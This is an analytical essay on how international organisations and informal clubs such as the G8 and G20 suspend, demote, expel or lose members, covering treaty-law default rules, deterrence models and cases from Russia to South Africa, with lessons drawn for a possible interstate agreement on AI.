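# Suspension, Demotion and Withdrawal of Members in International Clubs and Agreements, and What They Mean for an Agreement on AI

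## What a member can lose, and what still binds it

A state that joins an international organisation or agreement takes on duties and gains rights, such as a vote, a seat on a governing body or access to loans. If it breaks the rules, the other members can take away some or all of those rights, and the state can decide to leave. Suspended and expelled states both lose their say, but only a suspended state must still obey the organisation's rules.

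The Commonwealth, an association of states most of which Britain once ruled, suspended Nigeria in November 1995 after the country's military government executed the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa. All the heads of government except The Gambia's supported the suspension, which was to last until Nigeria returned to the association's declared principles. They also called for the release of 43 prisoners and threatened to expel Nigeria if they saw no progress. Carmody (1996), in *On Expelling Nigeria from the Commonwealth*, concluded that the Commonwealth could expel Nigeria but should do so only as a last resort, partly because an expelled Nigeria would be free to behave as it saw fit. States that sign an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same difficulty if one of them broke the agreement's central rule, because expelling that state would punish it but also free it from its obligations.

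### The four moves

Demotion, suspension and expulsion are membership sanctions, by which the other members take away some or all of a state's rights. Withdrawal is the state's own decision to leave. Lawyers also call withdrawal from a treaty "denunciation".

Demotion removes particular rights, such as a vote, a seat or funding, while the rest of membership continues. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the governing body of the International Labour Organization (ILO) cut off all but humanitarian technical assistance to Russia and stopped inviting it to meetings whose guest list the body controls. Russia remained a member. Suspension goes further and temporarily removes all right to take part. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a marine science organisation, suspended Russia in the same year. Expulsion ends membership by decision of the other members.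 The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations (UN), expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland.

| | Who decides | Rights lost | Obligations that stay | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion | The other members | Particular ones | All | The others restore the right |
| Suspension | The other members | Taking part, for a time | Normally all | The others lift the suspension, often on conditions |
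| Expulsion | The other members | All | Those already incurred, and those with another legal source | A new admission |
| Withdrawal | The state itself | All, once the notice period ends | All during the notice period; afterwards as for expulsion | Taking back the notice in time, or a new admission |

Legal writers often distinguish less sharply between these measures. Steininger (2021), in *With or Without You*, counts the loss of a single right as a form of suspension and prefers a scale from a lost vote to removal. Buscemi (2025), in *Membership sanctions*, adds the request to withdraw, by which members press a state to leave before they remove it. The Dutch jurist Henry Schermers held that suspension and expulsion hardly differ in practice. This is a fair description of the lost benefits, since a state shut out of every meeting gets little from remaining a member, but it overlooks the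 differences in the state's duties and in how it can return. Members can end a suspension by their own decision, and according to Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, they sometimes do so before the state has made all the changes they asked for. An expelled state has to apply for admission again.

### The default rules of treaty law

The obligations of a state that breaks or leaves a treaty depend first on the treaty's own terms. Where those terms do not cover the question, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) supplies default rules. These also apply to treaties that found international organisations, though under Article 5 an organisation's own rules come first.

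Article 54 lets a state leave on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties consent. Many exit clauses set a notice period, the time between a state's announcement and the day its membership ends. The League of Nations required two years' notice, and *Termination of Membership in U.N* (1960) records that a departing member also had to have fulfilled its international obligations by the end of that period. During the notice period the state is still a member with a member's duties. Article 68 lets it revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect.

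When a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that members cannot withdraw, which favours those who want to keep a state in. A state can overcome this presumption by showing that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, but it must still give at least twelve months' notice.

Article 60 deals with the opposite situation, in which a state stays and breaks the rules. It applies only to a material breach, which means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. When one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others have these remedies:

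- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend the treaty or terminate it, either between themselves and the offender or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any other party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of all.

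An arms-control treaty fits the last description, since restraint becomes dangerous for every party once one of them has built the forbidden weapon. But no single party can terminate the treaty on this ground. Termination requires the unanimous agreement of the other parties, so one friend of the offender can block it. The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, a party must notify the others of what it proposes and why, then wait at least three months except in cases of special urgency. If any party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and a party may start formal conciliation only after twelve months without one. Waiting quietly is also risky, because under Article 45 a state that knew of the breach and acquiesced in it loses the remedy.

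Suspending a treaty under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* differs from suspending a member of an organisation. A suspended member loses rights but keeps its duties, whereas suspending a treaty pauses the duties on both sides. Under Article 72, the parties need not perform toward each other during the suspension and must only refrain from acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. If the treaty exists to restrain states, suspending it can free the offender to do what it broke the treaty to do. An organisation avoids this problem if its charter allows it to suspend a member's rights alone.

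Under Article 70, unless the treaty provides otherwise, the parties no longer have to perform a treaty once it ends, but any right, obligation or legal situation already created by its execution remains. The same rule applies between a withdrawing state and each remaining party from the day the withdrawal takes effect. Suppose a treaty obliges its members to admit inspectors and pay annual dues, and a member gives twelve months' notice on 1 January. It must admit inspectors until the end of December, and may refuse new inspections after that. If it turns inspectors away in June, it commits a breach and remains responsible for that breach after it leaves. It also still owes any dues it failed to pay while it was a member.

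Such duties, which bind a state after its membership has ended, are surviving obligations. Under Article 43, a state that leaves a treaty must also keep obeying any rule in it that international law imposes independently, for instance through custom. A state that quits an organisation whose charter repeats the ban on aggression, for example, is still bound by that ban. Governments may still argue otherwise. PISM's *Prospects for Russia's Exclusion from International Structures* (2022), from a Polish foreign-policy institute, warned that Russia might treat a loss of membership as exempting it from some of its international obligations.

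A treaty's own terms override the default in Article 70, so drafters can write longer-lasting duties into the text. They have to do so in advance, because a state that is leaving has little reason to agree to them.

### Whether members can expel without a clause

Most international organisations cannot expel a state that violates its obligations, as the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras wrote in *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022). The Council of Europe can, and it expelled Russia in 2022. The European Union's treaties let the other governments suspend a member's rights and let a member leave, but they do not provide for expulsion, and Peers (2015) takes this to mean that expulsion is ruled out.

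Founders have had reasons to leave out a power to expel members. Many scholars regard expulsion as a poor sanction, because an organisation can no longer put pressure on a state it has expelled. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey (2019), in *Suspension and Expulsion of Members of the Council of Europe*, accept this for global bodies that work for peace and cooperation. They find it less convincing for a regional body built on shared values, where one defiant member out of a few dozen can discredit the whole organisation. Self-interest probably matters too, because a government negotiating a charter can imagine being expelled under it.

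Lawyers disagree about whether members may expel a state when the charter does not provide for expulsion. The American scholar Charles Fenwick argued in 1962 that an organisation has an implied right to expel a state that violates its founding document. He was writing about Cuba, whose government the other American states had just excluded from the inter-American system without an express clause allowing it. Carmody reached a similar conclusion about the Commonwealth. In the dispute over Greek debt, *Paradise Lost* defended a narrow right to expel a country from the eurozone as a last resort, but found that Greece did not come close to meeting the conditions. Others rely on Article 60. Mańko (2023), in *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations*, reports that some experts think members could terminate the founding treaty in relation to the offender alone, which would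 amount to expulsion.

The case against starts from the basic principle that an organisation has only the powers its members gave it. In *Outcasting the Aggressor*, her 2022 survey of the measures against Russia, Buscemi accepts that a power to suspend all of a member's rights arguably includes the power to suspend a few. But when the charter contains no sanction at all, she finds it hard to read one in. She also doesn't think Article 60 fits well. It requires a material breach of the founding treaty itself, and a state that invades its neighbour has not obviously breached a convention on marine science. It also requires unanimity, and its purpose is to restore a balance between the parties, whereas members who suspend a state usually want to coerce it.

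A last legal route is the countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another party stop a violation. Under the draft articles of the UN's International Law Commission, an organisation may take countermeasures against a member only if they are consistent with its own rules and no other appropriate means exist. If the member has broken the organisation's rules, those rules must also provide for countermeasures. Some scholars argue instead that general international law should apply when a charter does not address countermeasures.

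Governments have already suspended members without a clear power to do so. The ICES convention lets members deprive a state of rights only for unpaid contributions, yet they suspended Russia over the war by 18 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations suspended Russia and Belarus with similarly little legal basis, by 34 votes to none. Buscemi notes that courts are unlikely to rule on such decisions because the suspended state has no formal procedure for appeal. Still, the bodies in her survey that lacked a suitable clause went no further than suspension. Only the Council of Europe expelled Russia, and its statute expressly provides for ending a membership. Practice thus gives fair support to an implied power to suspend, but much weaker support to an implied power to expel. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey leave the Cuban argument undecided,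 but they are surely right that an expulsion has far more legitimacy when the charter expressly allows it.

### Clubs without a treaty

All these rules apply only to treaties, which the Vienna Convention defines as written agreements between states governed by international law. An informal club, such as the G8 or the G20, has no founding treaty or written membership rules, so a member can leave without denouncing a treaty or serving a notice period. The other members need no legal power to exclude it, since they can meet without it. But a club's promises are not legally binding, so an excluded state has no treaty duties that could survive its exclusion, and the remaining members cannot invoke Article 60 or Article 70 against it.

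The Commonwealth lies somewhere between the two types. It has a secretariat and a set of declarations, but several of the writers Carmody cites deny that it is an international organisation. Its leaders decide by consensus, which they take to mean the support of a significant majority, so no single state has a veto. Fiji became a republic after the coups of 1987, and by custom a member that became a republic had to reapply. Fiji did not, so the other leaders treated its membership as having lapsed, without expelling it.

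### More to withhold, and more members to persuade

An organisation can threaten a heavier loss as it grows, because each new member may bring a market, a laboratory or a contribution to a common fund. An offender could lose access to all of them. This holds only for excludable benefits, which members can withhold from one state while still providing them to the rest. For example, the World Bank could stop new lending to Russia in 2022 and go on lending to others. The general safety that comes from having fewer weapons in the world is not excludable, because members cannot withhold it from a single country.

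As a body grows, it also gains governments whose agreement may be needed to sanction a member. Steininger observes that most institutions have no automatic procedure for sanctions, so the members decide whether even to open the debate. High majority requirements then create veto points, especially in large organisations. Some bodies require more than a majority. According to a University of Toronto comparison, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations refers serious breaches to a summit that decides by consensus, and another regional body requires a unanimous vote of all members except the state concerned.

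The voting rule greatly affects whether a suspension passes. Suppose each of the other members has a 95 percent chance of agreeing to a suspension, independently of the rest. Under unanimity, ten members all agree about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and fifty members only about 8 percent of the time. Under a two-thirds rule, both groups almost always reach the threshold. Real governments do not decide independently, because they have allies and trading partners, and a bloc of slightly more than a third can stop a two-thirds vote. A state that expects to break the rules therefore has an interest in which countries join after it.

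Whether abstentions count as votes can also decide the outcome. The League's Covenant required unanimity to expel a member, and four states abstained on expelling the Soviet Union. The expulsion passed because the presiding officer ruled that abstentions did not count. The World Tourism Organization requires two-thirds of the members present and voting to suspend a member. In 2022 it suspended Russia by a reported 40 votes to 11, with 40 abstentions. The votes in favor were 78 percent of those cast for or against, but only 44 percent if the abstainers count as voting.

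Members that start with a unanimity rule may find it hard to replace later. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind existing parties that do not accept it, while states that join afterwards normally do so under the amended text. Founders who expect a small agreement to grow can avoid this problem by including a two-thirds rule and a rule on abstentions in the original treaty.

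## When the threat of exclusion deters a breach

A government that is thinking of breaking an agreement can weigh what it would gain against what it might lose. Suppose it is considering defection, a deliberate breach of the central obligation in order to gain an advantage. The threat of exclusion should deter it when

p × q × V > G.

The threat of exclusion deters a breach only if the gain from defecting is less than the value of the benefits the other members would withhold, multiplied by the chance that they detect the breach and the chance that they then act.

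- p is the probability that the others discover the breach and can show who committed it.
- q is the probability that, once they know, they exclude the offender and keep it excluded.
- V is the present value of what the offender would lose. If the benefits are worth b a year and exclusion lasts T years, V = b(1 + d + d² + … + dᵀ⁻¹), where d is the weight, below 1, that the government gives to next year compared with this one. A government that cares little about the future has a low d, so the threat means less to it.
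- G is the net gain from defecting compared with obeying. It includes anything the offender keeps after its exclusion, such as a finished weapon.

Because p, q and V multiply, a very low value for one can cancel high values for the others. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) point out in *Outcasting* that p was long low for rules against oil pollution at sea, because inspectors had trouble connecting a slick to a ship. Joint economic sanctions are an example of a low q. Drezner (2000) blames their failure less on bargaining than on enforcement, because firms evade the sanctions and governments backslide.

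The other members also need a reason to carry out the threat. Each must lose less by excluding the offender than by tolerating it. Exclusion deprives a member of whatever the offender provided, such as trade or contributions. Tolerance exposes it to the further harm that exclusion would have prevented, including breaches by other states that follow the offender's example. If many members would lose more by excluding the offender, q falls, and the offender can usually see this in advance.

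### A club of 10 and a club of 30

The following numbers are invented. Each member of a club of 10 provides every other member with benefits worth $1 billion a year and can withhold all of them, so an excluded member loses $9 billion a year. Exclusion lasts five years, and governments value each year's losses 10 percent less than the previous year's, so V is about $37 billion. If the chance of detection is 80 percent and the gain from defecting is $20 billion, the threat deters only if q is at least 68 percent.

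When the club grows to 30, an excluded member loses $29 billion a year and V rises to about $119 billion, so a q of 21 percent is now enough to deter a breach. But growth also changes who votes on exclusion. The table assumes that the offender has no vote, that the nine other founders each vote for exclusion with a probability of 90 percent, and that all members decide independently. It gives q, followed by the expected loss p × q × V, which has to exceed $20 billion.

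| Voting rule | Club of 10 | Club of 30, newcomers also 90% likely to vote yes | Club of 30, newcomers 40% likely to vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 39%, $11 billion | 5%, $4 billion | Almost zero |
| Two-thirds | 99%, $29 billion | Over 99%, $95 billion | 7.5%, $7 billion |
| Simple majority | Over 99%, $29 billion | Over 99%, $95 billion | 75%, $71 billion |

Under unanimity, the threat fails to deter at either size, and growth weakens it further even though the possible loss triples. Under a two-thirds rule, the effect of growth depends on who joins. The threat becomes three times as strong if the newcomers are as willing as the founders to vote yes, but it no longer deters if they are only 40 percent likely to do so. At 50 percent, q would be 28 percent and the expected loss $27 billion, which is enough to deter. The 40 percent figure is plausible, given how many members abstained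 when the World Tourism Organization suspended Russia. Under a simple majority, the threat deters even with the more reluctant newcomers, though growth still lowers the chance of action from near certainty to 75 percent.

What exclusion costs the other members helps explain such reluctance. A typical member of this club gives up $1 billion a year by excluding the offender, or about $4 billion over the five years. If tolerating the breach would cost it $6 billion, it should vote for exclusion. But a member that gets three times as much from the offender would give up about $12 billion, and should vote against. So admitting a likely offender's main trading partners increases what the offender would lose if excluded, but makes exclusion less likely.

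### Benefits that members can withhold

Yale professors Hathaway and Shapiro call enforcement by exclusion "outcasting". They developed the idea to answer an old objection that international law is not really law because it has no police to enforce it. They reply that legal systems have often managed without police. The medieval Church, for example, denied itself most forms of physical punishment, but it could forbid Christians to talk, eat or do business with someone it had excommunicated.

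Modern organizations do some outcasting themselves. The World Health Organization's assembly can suspend the voting rights and services of a member that does not pay its dues. More often, organizations leave outcasting to other states. If the Universal Postal Union suspends a member's rights, the remaining members no longer have to deliver mail to or from that country.

V includes only excludable benefits, and many agreements produce few of them. A treaty on the ozone layer, for example, protects offenders too, and the other members cannot sensibly retaliate by releasing more of the harmful chemicals. Negotiators can address this by adding a separate benefit that members can withhold. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy ozone, lets its parties trade those chemicals with each other but not with outsiders. The parties can suspend the trading rights of a member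 that exceeds its limits. Members of an AI agreement might restrict trade in computing chips in a similar way.

Exclusion works best when the offender depends on the other members for the benefit it would lose. States can stop selling something without the buyer's cooperation, but a port that orders a substandard ship to stay may have to use force if the crew ignores the order. The other members must also still be cooperating with the offender in some way that they can stop. By 2011 other countries had isolated Myanmar so thoroughly that, in Hathaway and Shapiro's view, outcasting could do little to influence it.

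### Why members may not carry out the threat

The more a state contributes to a club, the more the others lose by excluding it. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of Antigua, which won a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against American restrictions on online gambling. An arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend trade obligations toward the United States worth up to $21 million a year, but it had not done so when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote in 2011. Antigua bought 58 percent of its imports from the United States and relied on the country for regional security.

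One remedy is to make exclusion compulsory, so that no member can leave the burden to the others. After the bombings of two airliners, one over Lockerbie in Scotland, the UN Security Council ordered all member states to impose sanctions on Libya, which eventually handed over the suspects for trial. But members must broadly agree to this first. Britain and France objected to punitive sanctions against South Africa in 1963, and the UN arms embargo on the country remained voluntary until 1977.

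The economist Scott Barrett has built a theory of treaties around this difficulty. No outside authority can force states to keep their agreements, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means its members must have their own reasons to join, comply and punish violators. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modeled such treaties in two ways, and in both models they achieved little when many countries shared a resource.

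Threats of heavy punishment are hard to believe. A larger breach brings a larger gain, so only a larger punishment can deter it, and a larger punishment usually does more harm to those who impose it. A standard result in game theory holds that patient players who expect to meet again can sustain almost any degree of cooperation by threatening to punish each other. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that this assumes the players cannot renegotiate, which governments can do. After a breach, they may prefer a new bargain with the offender to years of punishment that also hurts them, and an offender that expects this has less to fear. With three or more players, full cooperation may then be impossible. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the greatest gains.

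He also links breach to withdrawal. A state that gives proper notice and leaves no longer has to comply, so a penalty that falls only on members may persuade a would-be offender to leave first. The largest breach that members realistically need to deter is a state staying in but behaving exactly as it would outside. A credible threat of a penalty large enough to keep that state from leaving will also keep it from cheating. Exclusion therefore has little force against a state that would be content to leave.

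A case in Barrett (2008), *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, shows what makes a penalty credible. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on steel that the WTO found illegal. WTO rules allowed the European Union to respond with tariffs of its own, and it chose products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat was credible because Europe had a reason to carry it out and the harm would have fallen on the United States alone.

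The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had much weaker penalties. A country that exceeded its emission limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in the next period. But the country also had to agree to its new limit for that period, so it could insist on a generous one and escape the penalty. The other parties could suspend its right to trade emission permits, which is a form of demotion. But suspending a large seller would have hurt buyers by raising the price of permits, and suspending a large buyer would have hurt sellers by lowering it. Barrett doubted that the parties would suspend a large trader.

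Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, stood to gain from enforcing its trade ban, because the ban kept production of the banned chemicals from moving to countries outside the treaty. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties implicitly threatened to restrict its trade, and according to Barrett this worked. Such successes are easy to overlook, because members never have to carry out a threat that works, so statistics on suspensions leave them out.

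### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a penalty that would benefit the countries imposing it. Each member of his club would adopt a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it because foreign sellers lower their prices to stay competitive, and so bear part of the tariff's cost.

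He tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions, each of which joins only if it gains by joining. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the carbon prices he tried. At $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough to bring them all in. At $50, a tariff of 5 percent secured more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff.

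In the model, if the other high-income countries have joined at $25 a ton and there is no tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. A 4 percent tariff reverses this, making it $44.1 billion better off joining. Part of that gain comes from avoiding the tariff and part from collecting it on countries that are still outside.

Few countries join the club at a carbon price of $100 because a higher price makes staying out more profitable, while a given tariff hurts no more than before. In the deterrence condition, G rises but V does not. V may even fall, because a tariff that only a few countries charge does outsiders little harm. A club that requires a lot of its members from the start may therefore never grow large enough for its penalty to matter.

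Nordhaus makes the strong assumptions that governments amend trade law to permit the tariff and that outsiders do not retaliate. He presents the results as an extended example rather than a draft treaty. A later, more detailed model of industries and supply chains gives the idea qualified support. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, report that a climate club could achieve between 33 and 68 percent of what a globally optimal carbon price would. Carbon taxes at the border, without the threat, would achieve only 3.4 percent.

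### Do states break treaties on purpose?

All these models treat a breach as a calculated choice, but Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think it often isn't. They assume that states tend to keep their treaties, which they find plausible but admit nobody can prove or disprove. Officials have little time to reconsider the pros and cons of every obligation, so they normally follow the existing rule. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests.

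Scholars who share this outlook form what their critics call the managerial school. They trace most non-compliance to unclear rules, governments' lack of capacity to comply, and social or economic changes beyond governments' control. Chayes and Chayes call sanctions "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy". These scholars would instead settle disputes over what the rules mean, help weak states comply, and make each state's conduct visible to the rest. They expect visibility to discourage even deliberate cheating, since a breach brings less advantage if others soon discover it. On this view, members misuse suspension when they apply it to a state that could not comply, because suspension does not supply the money or trained staff the state lacks and may cut it off from help.

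*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has played little part in this. It disputes the inference that enforcement is unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to sign and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. The paper compares the inference to that of a school board member who hears no more wrong notes at concerts after rehearsals are cut and decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestra now plays easier pieces.

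She should have measured difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues call this "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States gain little by cheating on a shallow treaty, so it needs little enforcement. In their model, two states would each charge tariffs of 100 percent if they had no agreement. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each state must be ready to answer a violation by abandoning the agreement for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of abandoning the agreement forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The offender must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the violation, and that gain may be more or less than the harm it did to others.

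Barrett considers both sides incomplete, because neither properly separates keeping members in a treaty from making them comply. Real cases also don't always fit one side neatly. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but its emissions in 2005 were 30 percent above its target. Barrett notes that the government that ratified the treaty never adopted the policies needed to comply, and its successor gave up on the target. Canada does not seem to have secretly planned to exploit the other parties, but it did not lack capable officials or a clear rule either.

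For shallow agreements, the managerial school probably gives better advice. For an agreement that asks states to give up something they badly want, the argument of Downs and colleagues is stronger, though it rests more on logic and a simple model than on a record of deep treaties that failed for lack of punishment. Members of such an agreement will still face both kinds of breach, and they need to be able to tell them apart before they vote. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that the rules almost always require a formal ruling before states not directly harmed by a breach can join in the outcasting. A ruling takes time, but it makes a doubtful accusation harder for members to use as an excuse to drop their own obligations.

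## Exclusion from clubs with no written rules: the G8 and the G20

An informal club has no court or council to rule on whether a member has broken its obligations, so the other members judge for themselves. In March 2014, seven members of the G8 did so within days.

### How the G7 excluded Russia

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose leaders have held yearly summits since the 1970s. Russia joined in the late 1990s, which made the group the G8. The members take turns hosting, and Russia had planned to host the June 2014 summit in Sochi. Earlier that year, it annexed Crimea, a part of Ukraine.

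Because Russia was hosting the summit in Sochi, the other members could not exclude it by withholding an invitation. Their leaders met in The Hague on 24 March and announced in *The Hague Declaration* (2014) that they would suspend their own participation in the G8. Instead of going to Sochi, they would meet in Brussels at the same time, as the G7. They also told their foreign ministers not to attend an April meeting in Moscow and arranged for their energy ministers to meet without Russia.

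The other seven members of the G8 each stopped attending its meetings and did not formally suspend or expel Russia, so nobody had to argue about whether they had an implied power to suspend. Newspapers nevertheless reported that the G7 had suspended Russia, and some later wrote that it had expelled Russia.

Shortly before the statement came out, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the G8 was an informal club with "no membership cards" and that nobody could throw anybody out of it, according to DW's *Russia outcast in G8 suspension* (2014). He was right that the G8 was informal, but this did little to help Russia, because the other seven members could meet elsewhere without it.

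Lavrov also said that the G20 now discussed all the important issues, and The Moscow Times' *Russia Suspended From G8 Over Crimea Annexation* (2014) quoted him as saying that Russia did not "cling" to the G8. With Russia about to be excluded, he had an obvious reason to play down the loss. Still, Russia could meet the same seven leaders in the G20, along with those of China and India, so the excludable benefit was probably small. Russian troops seized a Ukrainian naval base at Feodosia on the day of the declaration. Russia kept Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. Exclusion did not reverse the breach, and it is hard to tell what effect it had by itself because the G7 had also imposed economic sanctions.

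### The way back

The seven wrote that they would stay away "until Russia changes course" and the G8 could again have a meaningful discussion. They called on Russia to respect Ukraine's territorial integrity, open talks with its government and accept offers of international mediation and monitoring. They did not say which of these steps would be enough for reinstatement or who would decide, so in practice Russia could return only when the others were willing to meet with it.

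Russia announced in 2017 that it was leaving the G8 permanently. Because the G8 had no founding treaty, Russia had no notice period to serve and no obligations to the club that continued after it left. In the declaration, the other seven members had reminded Russia of its international obligations, above all the ban on taking another state's territory, but these had never depended on the G8.

President Donald Trump has called for Russia's return several times since 2018. In 2020, when the United States was due to host, he proposed inviting President Vladimir Putin. Britain and Canada objected, and the summit never took place. In June 2025 he again called the exclusion a mistake, and that November his government included Russia's return to the G8 in a 28-point plan to end the war in Ukraine. Fortune (2025) reported that the idea surprised Ukraine and its allies. None of these calls brought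 Russia back in those years. One government cannot restore the G8 by itself, because the others would have to attend.

### Two attempts to keep Russia out of the G20

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers, and its leaders have met since 2008. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. Each year a different country holds the presidency, sends the invitations and chairs the meetings. By custom, members decide by consensus.

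Australia held the G20 presidency in 2014, and its foreign minister, Julie Bishop, suggested that Russia might be barred from the November summit in Brisbane. According to UPI (2014), this prompted a reply from the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), whose foreign ministers were also in The Hague on 24 March. In the version of their statement published by South Africa's foreign ministry, *Chairperson's Statement on the BRICS Foreign Ministers Meeting* (2014), they objected that the G20 belongs to all its members equally and that no one member can "unilaterally determine its nature and character". That version mentions only a "media statement" about the summit, while an Indian government version (BRICS, 2014) refers openly to the possible exclusion of Russia. Prime Minister Tony Abbott conceded that the G20 worked by consensus and that Australia had no right to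 refuse a member, and Putin attended the summit.

The second attempt to remove Russia from the G20 followed its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. President Joe Biden said Russia should leave, while China replied that no member had the right to expel another. Indonesia, the host that year, kept Russia's invitation in place and also invited President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine as a guest. In April the American, British and Canadian finance ministers walked out of a G20 meeting when their Russian colleague spoke, but their governments kept attending. Putin stayed away from the November summit in Bali and sent Lavrov. Zelensky presented a ten-point peace plan to the leaders by video.

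### Why the G8 could do it and the G20 could not

The G7 countries lost very little by meeting without Russia, because they returned to a format they had used for two decades before it joined, and seven of the eight governments remained. Walking out of the G20 to exclude Russia would have harmed Western members more than tolerating its presence did, because they would have lost their regular meeting with China, India, Brazil and Indonesia and been left with only the G7.

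The members of the two groups also saw the breach differently. All seven G7 members condemned the annexation, whereas China abstained in the UN Security Council vote on a resolution declaring the Crimean referendum illegal. In 2022 several G20 governments again declined to treat the invasion as a reason to stop meeting Russia. Some may also have worried that if the group removed Russia over Ukraine, it could later remove them over something else.

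Neither the G8 nor the G20 had a rule about who should decide whether to exclude a member. This did not matter in the G8, because every member except Russia agreed to exclude it. In the G20, governments disagreed about excluding Russia and neither side could settle the question by a vote, so the decision fell to the host. Australia and Indonesia both invited every member when they hosted.

This explanation can be checked against three northern bodies that governments set up by political declaration, without a founding treaty: the Arctic Council, the Council of the Baltic Sea States and the Barents Euro-Arctic Council. All three are small, and in each of them the other members condemned Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and stopped working with Russia within weeks.

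The Arctic, Baltic and Barents councils stopped working with Russia in different ways. Russia was chairing the Arctic Council when the seven other states paused their own participation, as the G7 had done. They later resumed some projects that didn't involve Russia. The Baltic council suspended Russia, which withdrew in May 2022. The Barents members halted activities involving Russia, which left in September 2023, complaining that the others had blocked its turn as chair.

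*How to Deal With the Rotten Apple in the Basket?* (Stieger, 2023), a master's thesis based on 12 expert interviews, found that the members acted mainly because they thought it would be wrong to carry on as before. They saw the invasion as severe and as an attack on the group's shared identity, and they wanted to show their disapproval internationally. Weighing gains and losses mattered less to whether they acted, but it helps explain why they acted differently. The Arctic states had good reason to be careful because they could hardly replace Russia, which has about half of the Arctic coastline. If Stieger is right, members of a small, like-minded club may exclude an offender even when they don't expect to change its behaviour. That would make the threat of exclusion more credible without increasing what the offender stands to lose.

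### South Africa in 2026

The G20 host declined to exclude a member in 2014 and 2022 when others wanted it to, and in 2026 the host excluded a member despite the others' objections.

South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025, and the United States was due to take over in 2026. Trump boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, alleging that South Africa persecuted its white minority. Experts reject that charge, and an Associated Press report, carried by Naharnet as *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026), calls his claim of genocide baseless. The United States wanted an embassy official to receive the presidency at the summit. South Africa refused because it considered the official too junior to receive it from President Cyril Ramaphosa, and the handover took place later at a government building. Trump announced that he would not invite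 South Africa to the 2026 summit.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave the American reasons for excluding South Africa in *America Welcomes a New G20* (Rubio 2025), published in December 2025. Most of his complaints were about matters outside the G20, including South Africa's racial and land policies, its relations with Iran and its weak economy. But he also accused South Africa of misusing the G20 presidency by ignoring American objections to joint statements, blocking American contributions to negotiations and publishing personal details of American officials. He wrote that South Africa could return when it had made the "tough decisions" needed to fix its system. This condition is even vaguer than the one the G7 set for Russia, and the United States alone would judge whether South Africa had met it.

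The G20 has no written rule that South Africa could have broken. The closest thing to one is the custom of deciding by consensus, which each side accused the other of violating. American officials objected that South Africa had presented the Johannesburg declaration as a consensus despite US opposition. Ramaphosa's office replied that the United States had chosen to stay away. In a statement published by the G20 Research Group as *President Cyril Ramaphosa Notes US statement on South Africa's G20 Participation* (2025), it added that South Africa was a member "in its own name and right".

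On 4 December 2025 American officials told South Africa that it could not attend any event during the United States' G20 presidency, not just the summit. The ban included meetings of ministers, working groups and sherpas, the officials who prepare the summits. The United States also dropped the troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts work together, and which would have given South Africa a role as the previous host. Fortune noted that the host could presumably enforce such a ban by refusing visas.

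South Africa asked the other G20 members to raise its exclusion at the first sherpa meeting. Its diplomatic note warned of the precedent and distinguished between a state that chooses to stay away and one that others shut out (Fabricius, 2025, *SA formally asks fellow G20 members to object to its exclusion*). Zane Dangor, South Africa's sherpa, said most of his colleagues would object to breaching the norm that members can be uninvited only by consensus.

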